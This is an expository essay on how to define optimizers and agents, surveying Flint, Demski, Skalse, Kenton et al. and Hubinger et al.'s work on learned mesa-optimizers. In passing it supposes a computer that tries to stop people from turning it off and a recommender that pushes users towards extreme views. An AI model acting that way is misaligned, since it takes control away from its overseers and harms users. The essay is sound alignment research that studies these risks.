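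We could accept this and say that optimizers exist only from the point of view of people who don't know how a thing works. A commenter defended this position with the example of bubbles in boiling water, which appear, grow, split, merge and vanish much as bacteria do. Nobody treats bubbles as agents, the commenter argued, because we know what they are. Filan replied that he completely understood a certain algorithm for choosing between options with unknown payoffs, and could reproduce it at will, yet it still seemed to him to be optimizing. He also worried that programmers might unknowingly write or train a program that contains an optimizer. He wanted to be able to check the program before anybody ran it, so he rejected the predictive test and preferred a definition based on internal workings.

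Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize a newer form of the predictive test, proposed by MacDermott and colleagues. It treats a choice as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it by assuming that it maximizes some utility function. If a mouse searches for cheese in a maze without any, every path serves the goal equally well, so random wandering looks the same as perfect pursuit. This example does not refute the measure, which is always zero for a goal that the system cannot affect. A harder problem is how finely to specify the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and the same run fits all three. We can settle some of these questions by swapping the cheese and watching what happens, but the list of variants is endless. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness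 cannot be measured objectively, and that such a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system as a whole physical system that tends towards a small set of target states from any state in a larger set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The larger set is called the basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. This definition does not require imagining what would happen without the optimizer or assuming that it has a goal.

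A ball in a valley is a simple case. The system is the ball and the valley, the basin is all the places in the valley where the ball could start, and the target is the bottom. The ball still reaches the bottom if someone pushes it while it is rolling, but not if someone turns it into a cube or puts a barrier in its way. If we add a robot built to get the ball to the bottom, the new system can deal with the barrier, because the robot lifts the ball over it. Flint says that the second system has greater *robustness*. This depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be, which makes optimization a matter of degree.

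A tree is more robust than the ball. Flint imagines one in a sealed space 100 metres on each side, with good soil and air. The targets are all the states with a fully grown tree. There are very many, because the branches could divide in countless ways, but they are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the same atoms. If we move the soil, strip off leaves or even cut through the trunk, the tree grows back towards one of the targets.

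*Duality* is the degree to which we can separate the part of a system that optimizes from the part it optimizes. A robot moving a vase has high duality. We can put the vase almost anywhere and the robot will still find it, but a tiny change to the robot's memory may stop it from moving the vase at all. We cannot separate a tree this way. Natural selection produced trees, but it does not drive a tree's growth from a seed. The tree's DNA is not a separate optimizer either, because it does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and damaging it in a few cells makes little difference.

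*Retargetability* is how easily a small change can give the system a new target. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory could send the vase elsewhere. No microscopic change would make the ball roll to a different place, and changing the shape of the tree's leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells.

A capped bottle of water does not count as an optimizing system under Flint's definition. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. A person trying to make money does form an optimizing system with the rest of the economy, and the liver is a necessary part of it. But Flint thinks there is no answer to whether the liver is doing the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. A car stops without its fuel pump, but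 nobody calls the pump the true source of the car's motion. Flint therefore asks only whether the whole is an optimizing system, not which part is the optimizer.

This means, oddly, that the 20-switch lock, the card and a visitor who follows the card form an optimizing system, since the door ends up open from any of the 1,048,576 starting positions of the switches. The lock and the search program also form one. The two systems differ only in what they can withstand, since only the one with the program still works with a new setting. Similarly, a fixed policy network and the vehicle it drives up a hill can form an optimizing system, even though the network only multiplies and adds. Flint's example of an AI system that is not an optimizing system is a network that identifies faces in pictures. Such a network computes an answer once and does not correct it.

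### The basin of a square-root program

Flint's first example in *The ground of optimization* is a short program that computes the square root of two. It uses gradient descent to minimize $(x^2-2)^2$, with steps of 0.001 times the slope, and stops when the slope is smaller than $10^{-8}$. Flint points out that if somebody overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the next steps will correct it. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. He takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, but a little algebra shows that it does not. Each step replaces $x$ by

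$$x' = x\,(1.008 - 0.004x^2)$$

and what follows depends on the number in the brackets:

| New value of the estimate | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 1 | it reaches √2 after about 1,300 steps |
| 0 | the slope is zero, so the program stops at once and prints 0 |
| −0.5 | it goes to −√2 |
| 16 | it jumps to −0.256 and then goes to −√2 |
| 22 | it jumps to −20.4, then to 13.5, and then goes to √2 |
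| 23 | it jumps to −25.5, 40.5, −225 and about 45,000, and continues to grow |

When $x$ is above about 15.9, the number in the brackets is negative, so the estimate jumps across zero. When $x$ is above about 22.4, that number is less than −1, so each jump takes the estimate further from zero than before.

The program does have a basin, but it is smaller than Flint thought and has a strange shape. It contains 15 and 22 but not 16 or 20. Someone who tried a hundred values between 0.1 and 15 would see the program recover every time, and might well conclude that it always recovers. Any test based on behaviour has this weakness, because it shows only how the program responds to the disturbances somebody has tried.

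The size of the basin also depends on choices that are not part of the objective, such as the step size. If the steps were ten times smaller, the estimate would jump across zero only when it was above 50, and run away only when it was above about 70.7. This supports Flint's advice to study the whole system of program and computer, not just the function. If −√2 counts as a success too, the basin grows to include nearly every number between −22.4 and 22.4, with zero as the main exception.

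### How small is the target?

Readers raised several objections to Flint's essay, including one about a program that finds the lowest point of a function by algebra. The program works out a formula for the slope, solves for the place where the slope is zero and prints the answer, so it never makes a series of estimates that approach a target. Flint called this a fascinating case. Overwriting the program's half-finished algebra would usually ruin the answer, so it hardly fits Flint's definition of an optimizing system. It is an optimizer in Skalse's sense of solving an optimization problem, but Flint's definition is closer to the other sense, pushing the world in some direction.

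A deeper objection is that it isn't clear what makes a target set "small". The entropy of a closed system, which measures the number of microscopic arrangements it could be in, does not decrease. A mushroom that grows from spores in a sealed chamber gives off heat, and the atoms of the warm chamber with the mushroom can be arranged in more ways than those of the original chamber. Counted this way, the target set is larger than the set of starting states, so the mushroom is not an optimizing system. We could instead ignore the heat and describe only visible shape. But then a metal bar that is hot at one end counts as an optimizing system, because it moves from a wide range of temperature patterns to a uniform temperature. We could also enlarge any basin as much as we like by adding variables to the description that reset to zero at every step.

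Flint discusses a similar case, the universe as a whole, which moves towards maximum disorder. He answers that disordered states make up almost all possible states, so the target is not small. That answer also excludes the metal bar, but only if we count arrangements of atoms, and that count also excludes the mushroom. He suggests adding an external power source or a time limit to the definition, which accounts for the eventual decay of every closed system but does not settle how to count states. Someone still has to choose the description, as with the default distribution when measuring optimization power.

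The requirement of a small target also excludes some things that most people would call optimizers. One reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and whose goal ends once anyone disturbs the set. Its target set is the same as its basin, as with the bottle cap. Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on in a narrow range of circumstances, but humans probably could not get the superintelligent one off at all. These examples suggest that the range of disturbances a system can withstand matters more than the size of its target.

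A long review under *The ground of optimization* argues that the definition restates the standard concept of an attractor, a set of states towards which a system moves. Flint says that the two are very close. The reviewer adds that the words about disturbances are redundant, since a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin only gives it another starting point. The reviewer also thinks the definition should include learning, because an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without learning in the definition, the reviewer argues, pandemics and runaway global warming are "optimization risks" too, although they require very different solutions from AI. Dovetail accepts part of this criticism. *Defining optimization* counts attractors as optimizers but calls them boring, and describes agents as the more interesting class.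 It adds that a good definition should also explain why we cannot declare the exact outcome of whatever a system happens to do to be its target.

### Moving a pattern to new surroundings

To find out what a thing would do in other circumstances, we can change the circumstances and watch. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) works out how to do this in a very simple world. Conway's Game of Life is an endless grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every step a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A thing in this world is a pattern of live cells, so an experimenter can paste the same thing into any surroundings, or *context*. If $c(p)$ is context $c$ with pattern $p$ pasted into it, then

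$$p \text{ is robust for } P \text{ within } C \iff \text{for every } c\in C,\; c(p) \text{ eventually reaches a state in } P$$

Here $P$ is the set of target states and $C$ is a set of contexts. The basin of attraction is the largest $C$ for which the statement is true.

The post matches several of Flint's examples with patterns in Life. A glider is a group of five cells that travels across the grid. It corresponds to a satellite, since it does not return to its old course after a disturbance. An eater is a small pattern that can destroy gliders and then recover its shape. It corresponds to the ball in the valley, because the board ends up in the same state whether or not there were gliders. A block, a square of four live cells that stays as it is, corresponds to the bottle cap and does not count as an optimizing system.

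The block is a less clear case than this suggests. If we delete one of its cells, each of the other three still has two live neighbours and survives, while the empty corner has three and comes alive. The block repairs itself in one step, although a live cell placed next to it will probably destroy it. The post originally also listed the empty board as an optimizing system, because a few stray cells on it soon die. That example was removed because the same argument applies to every finite pattern, since stray cells far from the pattern also die.

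A pattern is retargetable if small changes to it give patterns that are robust for other targets. We can aim a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, at any quarter of the board by rotating it. Experts have built patterns in Life that work as computers, and we can give such a pattern a new target by changing its input. But then any context that alters the input also alters the target, so the post suggests that robustness and retargetability may conflict.

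Pasting patterns into contexts tests something we have already picked out. Dovetail's test is meant to locate an optimizer by crediting a region if changing it alone decides whether optimization happens. Dovetail's *Optimizer* says this may not be enough. In some systems, changing any one part might lead to optimization while changing several parts together does not, so no single region deserves the credit. A region may also stop being an optimizer when somebody moves it or changes its surroundings.

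Taken alone, the test would again count Filan's liver as an optimizer of his income, because two worlds that differ only in whether his liver works will also differ in whether he makes money. Dovetail proposes measuring an optimizer's robustness by how much its surroundings can change while it still succeeds, and we can use this measure to tell the liver from the rest of him. Filan could move to another city, change his profession and still earn money, but his liver would earn nothing if it were transplanted into somebody with no interest in money.

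### Changing the effects of actions

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a more specific experiment. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a company that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

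They explain the method with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

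and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, it should also learn to go left, in order to slip right. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right would behave identically in the original set-up but would not adapt to either change.

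Further experiments can separate the mouse's goal from the means to it. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which indicates that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these comparisons into an algorithm that identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy.

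This approach avoids two problems that they find in *Agents and Devices*. First, if a system makes only a single choice between left and right, its behaviour is already as short as a description can be, so assuming a goal cannot shorten it. Second, an observer who never intervenes may mistake the rock for an agent, since it does exactly what an agent trying to stop the water would do.

The answer often depends on whether we count the process that made the system as part of it. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy network whose weights are fixed after training is generally not an agent. Suppose somebody swaps the effects of pushing left and pushing right in the example of the vehicle on the hill. The trained network will keep producing the same outputs, so the vehicle will go the wrong way. But a network trained in the altered simulation will push in the right direction. The training process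 and the network together are therefore an agent, even though the network alone is not. The same is true of a thermostat and its designers. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

Both of Filan's counterexamples look different if we include the process that made the object. A bottle cap won't adapt to a wider bottle, but the manufacturer will make wider caps, so the cap and its manufacturer adapt as a system. The liver doesn't respond to changes in how people earn money, and natural selection shaped it in response to what helped animals digest food and survive, so the liver and the process that made it together optimize for something like survival rather than for bank balances.

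Leaving out this process can lead to mistakes about safety. A system that recommends content might push its users towards extreme views, because users with extreme views are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to score such a system on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of on real clicks, so that it would have no reason to change anybody's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from records of what users did. If people reacted differently to the recommendations, the records and the model would be different, and the system would learn a different policy. The system is then adapting to how it influences people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

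*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its concept of "functional agency" on this definition, partly because it does not require consciousness. The definition also fits large language models better than the vehicle example might suggest. Their weights are fixed too, but a user can often describe a change in the world in one sentence of a prompt, and the model may then act differently without any training.

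The test has limits too. Its results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the description of the mouse's world leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position looks like its goal. The algorithm distinguishes agents by their goals, so it counts a human and a robot with the same goal as one agent. Rajcic and Søgaard add that models of this kind become very hard to compute when several agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese and one sees the other move away from it, the first mouse's best response depends on whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

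The experiments can also be expensive. To find out how a training process would respond to a change in the world, someone has to train a new network in the altered world, perhaps many times. This is easy for a vehicle on a simulated hill, but hardly anyone could afford it for a large language model.

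## Does an optimizer have to search internally?

When retraining a network in altered environments is impractical, engineers could instead examine how it computes its answers. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its effects.

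Under this definition, an optimizer must meet four conditions. It must have a space of options, though it need not list them all. A route planner, for example, can generate possible routes through a road network as it goes along. The system must search this space, so that its output depends on how some options compare with others. It must also contain a representation of the objective, such as the instruction in the route planner's program to add up travel times. Finally, the search must take place inside the system itself, so the search done by gradient descent does not make a trained network an optimizer.

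Gradient descent and planning programs meet these conditions, while bottle caps and most image classifiers do not. A neural network can also meet them. TreeQN, for example, predicts the situations that various sequences of actions would lead to and searches this tree of predictions to estimate how good each action is. Engineers built that search in, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar algorithm in training.

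*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines optimizers by internal search rather than behaviour because we can infer an objective from what any system does. The paper calls this the system's *behavioral objective*. Even a brick has one, because its behaviour perfectly maximizes a function that equals 1 if the brick does exactly what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. We can't use such an objective to predict anything. A system that chooses its outputs by searching for a high score is more likely to push the world in a consistent direction, and we could in principle find its objective inside it.

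This last step is an assumption, as Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote. They mainly worry about a system that pursues a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherence. They consider this reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. It might not be sufficient, since a route planner that picked a new destination at random every minute would search constantly without pursuing a coherent objective. Whether search is necessary is harder to answer, and became the main subject of dispute.

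### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in reply to Hubinger and colleagues' definition. He argued that people use "optimization" for two quite different clusters of things, and that the definition was restricted to one of them, which he thought was not obviously the right choice.

A *selection process* can produce any candidate, find out how good it is and then try another. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, a program that repeatedly makes random changes to a candidate and accepts changes for the worse less often as it runs. Evaluating one candidate doesn't change the quality of the others, and only the final output matters. *Control vs Selection*, an essay that builds on Demski's, compares selection to finding a target with a device that can teleport you to any point in space and back. A *control process* gets only one path. A heat-seeking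 missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it cannot return to the launcher to try another route, and each turn affects where it can go next.

The difference affects how we measure optimization. For the lock with 20 switches, we can count the settings, and the program could try any of them. For a missile, the space of possibilities consists of flights that never took place, so somebody has to decide which flights were possible and what an unguided missile would have done. They may also have to choose a utility function, since the missile may not contain one. Demski therefore considered the measurement fairly objective for selection and very subjective for control.

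### From the bottle cap to the chess program

Demski then went through five things, from the least to the most like an agent.

A bottle cap can't sense anything or act on information. It doesn't represent or compare anything either, though it may seal a bottle very well.

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off, without ever comparing two possible actions. Actual thermostats represent the target as a number or the position of a dial. Demski pointed out that a similar device could have many sensors and many ways of correcting what they detect, without representing its target in any single place.

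Plants respond to light, water and much else, and they achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings. Demski compared them to very complex thermostats with no apparent representation of a target.

A heat-seeking missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target, so it can represent both its objective and part of its surroundings. But it probably steers by a formula. One standard formula, called proportional navigation, turns the missile at a rate proportional to how fast the direction of the target is changing. The missile calculates one turn and makes it, without comparing alternatives. Demski was not sure how real missiles work, but a missile that steers this way would not be an optimizer under the internal-search definition, and so would have no "goal" in that sense.

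A chess program takes in the position on the board, represents the rules and a way of scoring positions, and compares many options. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so a program that looks just one move ahead for each side has 400 sequences to consider. Playing chess is control, because every move in a real game counts and the program can't take one back, but the program chooses each move by selection.

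Only the chess program meets the internal-search definition. Demski thought things become "agent-like" somewhere earlier in the series. I think the missile is his best example, because it shows that representing an objective and searching are separate conditions. The missile has a target, a model and a way of using the model to reach the target. The only thing it doesn't do is compare alternatives, and it is about as dangerous as it would be if it did.

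### Searches within searches

The chess program is a controller with a search inside it, which is the best method engineers know for building powerful controllers. Such a system does well as a selector if it finds the options that score highest in its own model, and as a controller if it succeeds in the world. A route planner with an old map may always find the shortest route on the map and still send its user to a bridge that no longer exists. The search can be no better than the model, which is why Demski compared confusing selection with control to mistaking a map for the territory.

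Search can also happen before a controller is put to use. Engineers might train a network to steer a robot in a simulation, where trials are easy to run, and then put the finished network in a real robot. Natural selection works similarly but without a simulation, since genes are kept or lost depending on what survives.

A search can also contain a controller. A good search program has to decide which candidate to test next, and it cannot recover the computing time each test uses. Its decisions therefore form a single path, and the aim is to reach a good candidate quickly. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms, for example, build a model of where good candidates are likely to be. When each test takes a lot of computing time, a program may search such a model for the most informative test, which would put a selection process inside a control process that is itself inside a selection process.

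### Trying to draw the line

Demski had no precise definition of his two clusters, selection and control, so he tried several. One was that selection gets perfect feedback on each option, whereas control gets poor feedback until it is too late. This distinction works well at the extremes. A program that can run unlimited tests can check every option and output the best, while one that can't run any has to output a single untested option. But selection by gradient descent usually relies on imperfect feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

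The multi-armed bandit problem is a counterexample to another possible distinction, that earlier choices affect later ones only in control. In this problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with different and unknown average payouts. Pulling one lever doesn't change any of the machines, so every option remains as good as it was, but Demski considered the problem control. The gambler keeps the winnings and losses from every pull, and has to weigh learning about an unfamiliar machine against using the one that seems best.

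Demski thought his third criterion was the best so far. In selection only the end result matters, while in control every result along the way matters. Gradient descent is selection by this criterion, because it does no harm if the networks it produces in the first million steps are useless. The program at the 20-switch lock is also doing selection if wrong settings are harmless. If a wrong setting triggered an alarm, every try would matter, and the same code would face a control problem. Natural selection doesn't fit this criterion, however. Demski was sure that it is selection, but it has no final output, and organisms really die along the way.

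Demski ended by suggesting that the two terms may describe kinds of analysis more than kinds of thing. We can look at a training process from outside and ask how well the one network it delivers will do in use, which treats the process as having only one attempt. We can also look inside a controller for the parts that correspond to beliefs, goals and plans. Some things call for both kinds of analysis. When a chess program plays a person, we want to know whether it wins, and when we improve its search, we want to know which moves it considers. Demski wrote that he was probably still "somewhat confused" about the issue. But if he was right, the internal-search definition is about mechanism, and the missile's effectiveness is not evidence against it, though it is evidence that mechanism may not be the only thing worth asking about.

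### Problem-solvers and things that steer

Joar Skalse was one of Hubinger's co-authors, but his own essay, *Two senses of "optimizer"*, also applies the word to systems that don't search internally. His example of the first sense, a system that solves optimization problems, is a linear-program solver, which finds the best solution to a set of equations and inequalities. If somebody connected its output to a robot's controls, there would be no reason to expect the robot to push its surroundings in any particular direction. His example of the second sense is a simple reinforcement-learning agent that keeps a table of situations and actions. It learns to push its environment in a consistent direction, but Skalse says it runs no internal optimization algorithm.

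Some readers rejected the distinction, arguing that every computer is a physical object, so a solver already optimizes its environment by changing the voltages in its own circuits. Skalse answered by comparing a computer that solves linear programs very quickly with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. These are different machines, and the first might even be the better solver. Another reader added that side effects aren't enough, because a system steers its environment only if it systematically brings about a certain state.

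Another suggestion was that knowledge of the world separates a solver from a system that steers. If someone wrote a formula describing how the world works and asked an extremely powerful solver which actions would achieve a goal, the solver would look much more like a system that steers, at least once someone carried out the plan. Hubinger replied that he preferred to define both terms by mechanism, using "optimizer" for a system that searches and "agent" for an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions.

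Demski thought Skalse's distinction was the same as his own, perhaps in a more focused form. The two distinctions overlap a good deal, but a chess program is easier to describe in Skalse's terms, because Skalse's two senses don't exclude each other and the program both solves a problem and steers the game.

### Where the search takes place

John Wentworth proposed another division in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021). He imagined searching a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that does not exceed a reference weight. One method is to compare each rock with the reference on a balance, discard it if it is heavier, and otherwise keep the heavier of that rock and the best one so far. The other is to weigh every rock on a scale, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, use those numbers to find the best rock, and then fetch it. Both methods use the same algorithm, but the first applies it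 to the rocks themselves and the second to their recorded weights.

With 1,000 rocks, the balance method takes up to about 2,000 comparisons and has to be repeated for each new reference weight. The spreadsheet takes 1,000 weighings to set up, but only one more for each new reference weight. It can also answer other questions, such as which rocks together make up a certain weight. Wentworth called a map like this spreadsheet a capital investment, and thought its usefulness for many tasks explains why a system that searches in a map seems more like an agent than a thermostat does. But more can go wrong with the spreadsheet. The scale may drift, somebody may mistype a number, or the chosen rock may be hard to find again in the pile.

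Commenters questioned how clear this division is. One objected that a spreadsheet is also physical, so the two methods differ only in where they store information. Another noted that the map helps only if its maker recorded the right facts, since a list of weights is useless for finding the most beautiful rock. The same commenter cited Dennett's remark that a thermostat's goal is extremely abstract. The goal is to be in one of two states, and the thermostat would control the water level in a tub equally well if someone connected it to the tub. On this view, even a thermostat uses a map, though the map leaves out nearly everything.

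Wentworth claimed that his division usually captures what people mean by selection and control, because alternatives that did not happen exist only in a model. But it reclassifies some cases. Demski classed natural selection as a selection process, but it has no model and tests organisms by letting them live or die. The lock program also searches in the territory when it turns a real handle. If it had a wiring diagram, it could find the setting without touching the lock.

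### Searching now or searching beforehand

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022), the AI researcher Beren Millidge borrowed a distinction from statistics. A *direct* optimizer works out which action or answer scores best each time it faces a new situation. An *amortized* optimizer learns a mapping from inputs to solutions and then applies it. To amortize a cost is to spread it over time, and here the system does the heavy computation once, when it learns the mapping, and reuses the result.

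A direct optimizer is very nearly what Hubinger and colleagues mean by an optimizer, so Millidge's distinction is useful mainly for what it adds about systems that don't search internally. The internal-search definition puts a bottle cap and an excellent policy network in the same category, because neither searches. Calling the network amortized explains why it is so much more capable than the bottle cap, since it applies the results of a great deal of earlier search to many different inputs.

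Many systems combine search with a learned model. In AlphaGo, a policy network suggests promising moves, so the search through future positions can ignore most other moves. Lecture slides that MIT OpenCourseWare published for a 2024 course give "amortized inference" as another name for learning a model from data, and list tree search and best-of-$n$ sampling as ways to find the best answer to a particular query. Whether a system searches also depends on where we draw its boundary. A language model that writes one answer may or may not search internally, but if the system includes a best-of-$n$ program that scores sixteen of the model's answers and keeps the best, the system does search, even though the model's weights are the same.

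The table applies these distinctions to six systems. No author classified all six, so some entries extend a definition to a system its author did not discuss.

| System | Searches internally? | Selection or control? | Solves a problem or steers? | Map or territory? | Direct or amortized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | control | steers | territory | neither fits well |
| Missile that steers by formula | no | control | steers | territory | amortized, loosely |
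| Linear-program solver | yes | selection | solves | map | direct |
| Chess program | yes | control, with selection inside | both | map | direct |
| Policy network for the vehicle on the hill | no | control | steers | territory | amortized |
| Natural selection | only if fitness counts as represented | selection | steers, loosely | territory | direct, loosely |

The definitions agree most closely on the linear-program solver, which is a typical search algorithm. They disagree most about natural selection, which tests many candidates but has no stored goal of "reproduce as much as possible" to test them against. A literal reading of "explicitly represented" would therefore exclude evolution, which Hubinger and colleagues use as their biological example of a base optimizer. They describe evolution as selecting for fitness only "to a first approximation" and do not expect the comparison to hold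 in detail.

### A maximum found by algebra

The algebra program that one of Flint's readers described finds the best option without trying any others. Take the loss $(w-3)^2$ again. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, starting from 0, needs 36 steps to come within 0.001 of the answer. Newton's method, which divides the slope by the rate at which the slope itself changes, needs one:

$$w' = 0 - \frac{-6}{2} = 3$$

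The algebra program also gets 3, by solving $2(w-3)=0$ with practically the same arithmetic. Yet most people would call gradient descent a search and algebra a calculation, and would place Newton's method somewhere in between.

Algebra does not always remove the need for search, either. The slope of Flint's square-root function, $(x^2-2)^2$, is zero at three points: 0, √2 and −√2. Algebra has reduced infinitely many candidates to these three, but the program still has to do a very small search among them. It evaluates the function at each point, gets 4, 0 and 0, and discards $x = 0$.

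In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski arranged methods of finding an answer on a continuum. At one end is brute-force search over a large space, followed by searches that use rules of thumb to save time. Next are methods such as Newton's, which exploit the structure of a problem but still go through a series of possibilities, and methods such as calculus, which go straight to the answer. The last are decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of questions, and lookup tables. Demski saw no good place to divide the methods that search from those that don't.

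Demski introduced two terms for learned systems in 2020. A *mesa-searcher* runs an internal optimization algorithm, which makes it a mesa-optimizer by the original definition. A *mesa-controller* is any learned system that effectively steers towards an objective, whether it searches, works like a thermostat or has memorized what to do. Demski preferred the broader category for work on safety because equally effective systems are equally worrying, whether or not they search. Richard Ngo, another researcher, objected that it covers any highly competent policy, so the new term adds little. Demski then proposed excluding systems that are "totally myopic", such as a program that answers each question well without tending to steer what happens next, but he was not sure how to define this kind of myopia.

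### A table made by search

The lookup table at the end of Demski's continuum seems the clearest case of a thing that doesn't optimize. Tic-tac-toe has 4,520 possible unfinished positions. A program can search from each one to the end of the game and record a best move in a table, which a player can then use without searching. A second program could search at every turn instead. If ties between equally good moves are broken the same way, the table and the second program will choose the same move in every position. The second program is an optimizer under the internal-search definition, but the table is not.

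The searching program is easier to adapt if the rules change. If three in a row now loses, somebody only has to edit the line that scores a finished game. The table now lists moves that lead to a loss, so somebody has to run a search to make a new one. A full table is also impossible for some games. Chess has far more positions than any computer could store, so a chess program that plays well must compute something instead of looking everything up.

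But even a table can be hard to classify. Suppose that, instead of the best move, it stores whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. A program using it looks up every position it could reach with its next move, at most nine of them, and picks the best. The program now compares options by a stored score, so it seems to qualify as an optimizer, although it makes the same moves as before. Skalse's reinforcement-learning agent is hard to classify for the same reason. Agents of this kind often store an estimate of future reward for each action and take the action with the highest estimate. Skalse did not count that as running an optimization algorithm, but the internal-search definition doesn't obviously exclude it. I think a tiny search at the last step should therefore matter little in deciding what a system is.

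### Rules too tangled to separate

In both of these cases we know what the program does, but a network may contain nothing that resembles a list of options or a score. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) consider how we could recognize a search in such a network. They ask where the bits of optimization come from when a system finds a solution.

An optimizer can narrow its options by using knowledge as well as by trying candidates. Somebody who learns that the 20-switch lock opens with exactly one switch up has only 20 settings left to try. This fact supplies about 15.7 of the 20 bits needed to open the door, and trying the remaining settings supplies about 4.3. Human experts do much of their work this way. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do because they store groups of pieces as single units, but their advantage disappears when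 the pieces are placed randomly. Their concepts thus leave out most possible arrangements of the pieces, so they have less to search.

People also search through constraints instead of solutions. A chess player may look for threats, because any successful plan must deal with them, and someone planning a long trip knows it will probably include a flight before choosing a specific one. The options in a search may therefore not look like answers, so someone who looked inside a chess network for a list of candidate moves could miss a search over threats. NicholasKees and janus add that the goal may be equally hard to recognize. We know whether the target in a hand-written program is a set of coordinates or a rule for scoring positions, but nobody knows what form a target would take in a search that a network has learned.

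One suggested way to detect internal search is to look for a part that would work for many targets and a separate part that supplies the current target. A system that can take on new problems needs something like this. Even a system with a fixed goal might need it if it breaks a problem into smaller ones, because it then has to search for different things at different times.

But a network may instead consist of what they call "a giant bag of heuristics". For example, a chess-playing network might contain only rules like "if the king is exposed, put a pawn in front of it". This rule both proposes a move and implies that the move is good, so we can't assign it to a search module or a scoring module. Many thousands of overlapping rules like this might together play strong chess. Such a network would be a controller in Demski's sense and an example of amortized optimization, but the facts about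 its interior might not settle whether it searches. Failing to find a search wouldn't prove that there is none, since the search might use a format that the observer's tools can't detect.

### A goal without a search

Because "search" is hard to define, Demski considered dropping it and keeping the other half of the definition. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he suggests that the critical question may be whether a system represents its objective explicitly, perhaps separately from its knowledge of the world. By this test, the missile would have a goal, and so would a program that used calculus to combine a goal with knowledge of the world, but a table of moves would not.

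Demski argued that there is little reason to expect a system without a represented goal to go wrong systematically. If one entry in the noughts-and-crosses table is bad, we have no reason to expect similar errors in the others. But a thermostat set five degrees too high will overheat the room every day, because all its decisions depend on the same number. He did not think this argument was strong enough to replace mesa-control as the general concern, but he thought a successful theory might start from it.

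But representation also comes in degrees. The thermostat's dial is easy to find because an engineer put it there. Demski's other kind of thermostat has many sensors and makes many separate corrections. The room would still settle at some temperature, but someone who wanted the room two degrees warmer would have no single number to change and might have to adjust every rule.

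## When does an optimization process produce another optimizer?

Even without a sharp line between search and other kinds of calculation, we can ask how much of the work of finding good outputs happens in training and how much happens at run time. For example, a factory that makes machines for opening 20-switch locks can find the settings for a few known locks beforehand and store them in the machine. If nobody knows which locks the machine will be used on, it has to search for the settings at run time.

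Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar choice for trained networks. They hypothesize that reaching a given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits of optimization, because something has to rule out the policies that do worse. The base optimizer can supply these bits by tuning the network's responses, or the network can supply some of them itself by searching for a good action each time it acts. In 2019, developers of many networks used far more computation to train them than to run them, so Hubinger and colleagues expected most of the optimization to happen in training and to produce networks of finely tuned rules of thumb. The best programs for chess, Go and shogi were exceptions, because they searched through future moves at run time, using a search that engineers had written.

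### Dividing the work between training and run time

*Risks from Learned Optimization* makes the choice precise with a toy model. Suppose an environment contains $N$ cases, each requiring a completely different policy. The base optimizer applies $P$ bits of optimization in total, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The trained network applies $x$ bits of its own optimization in each case. The base optimizer must use $f(x)$ of its $P$ bits to produce such a network, which leaves $P-f(x)$ bits for tuning fixed responses.

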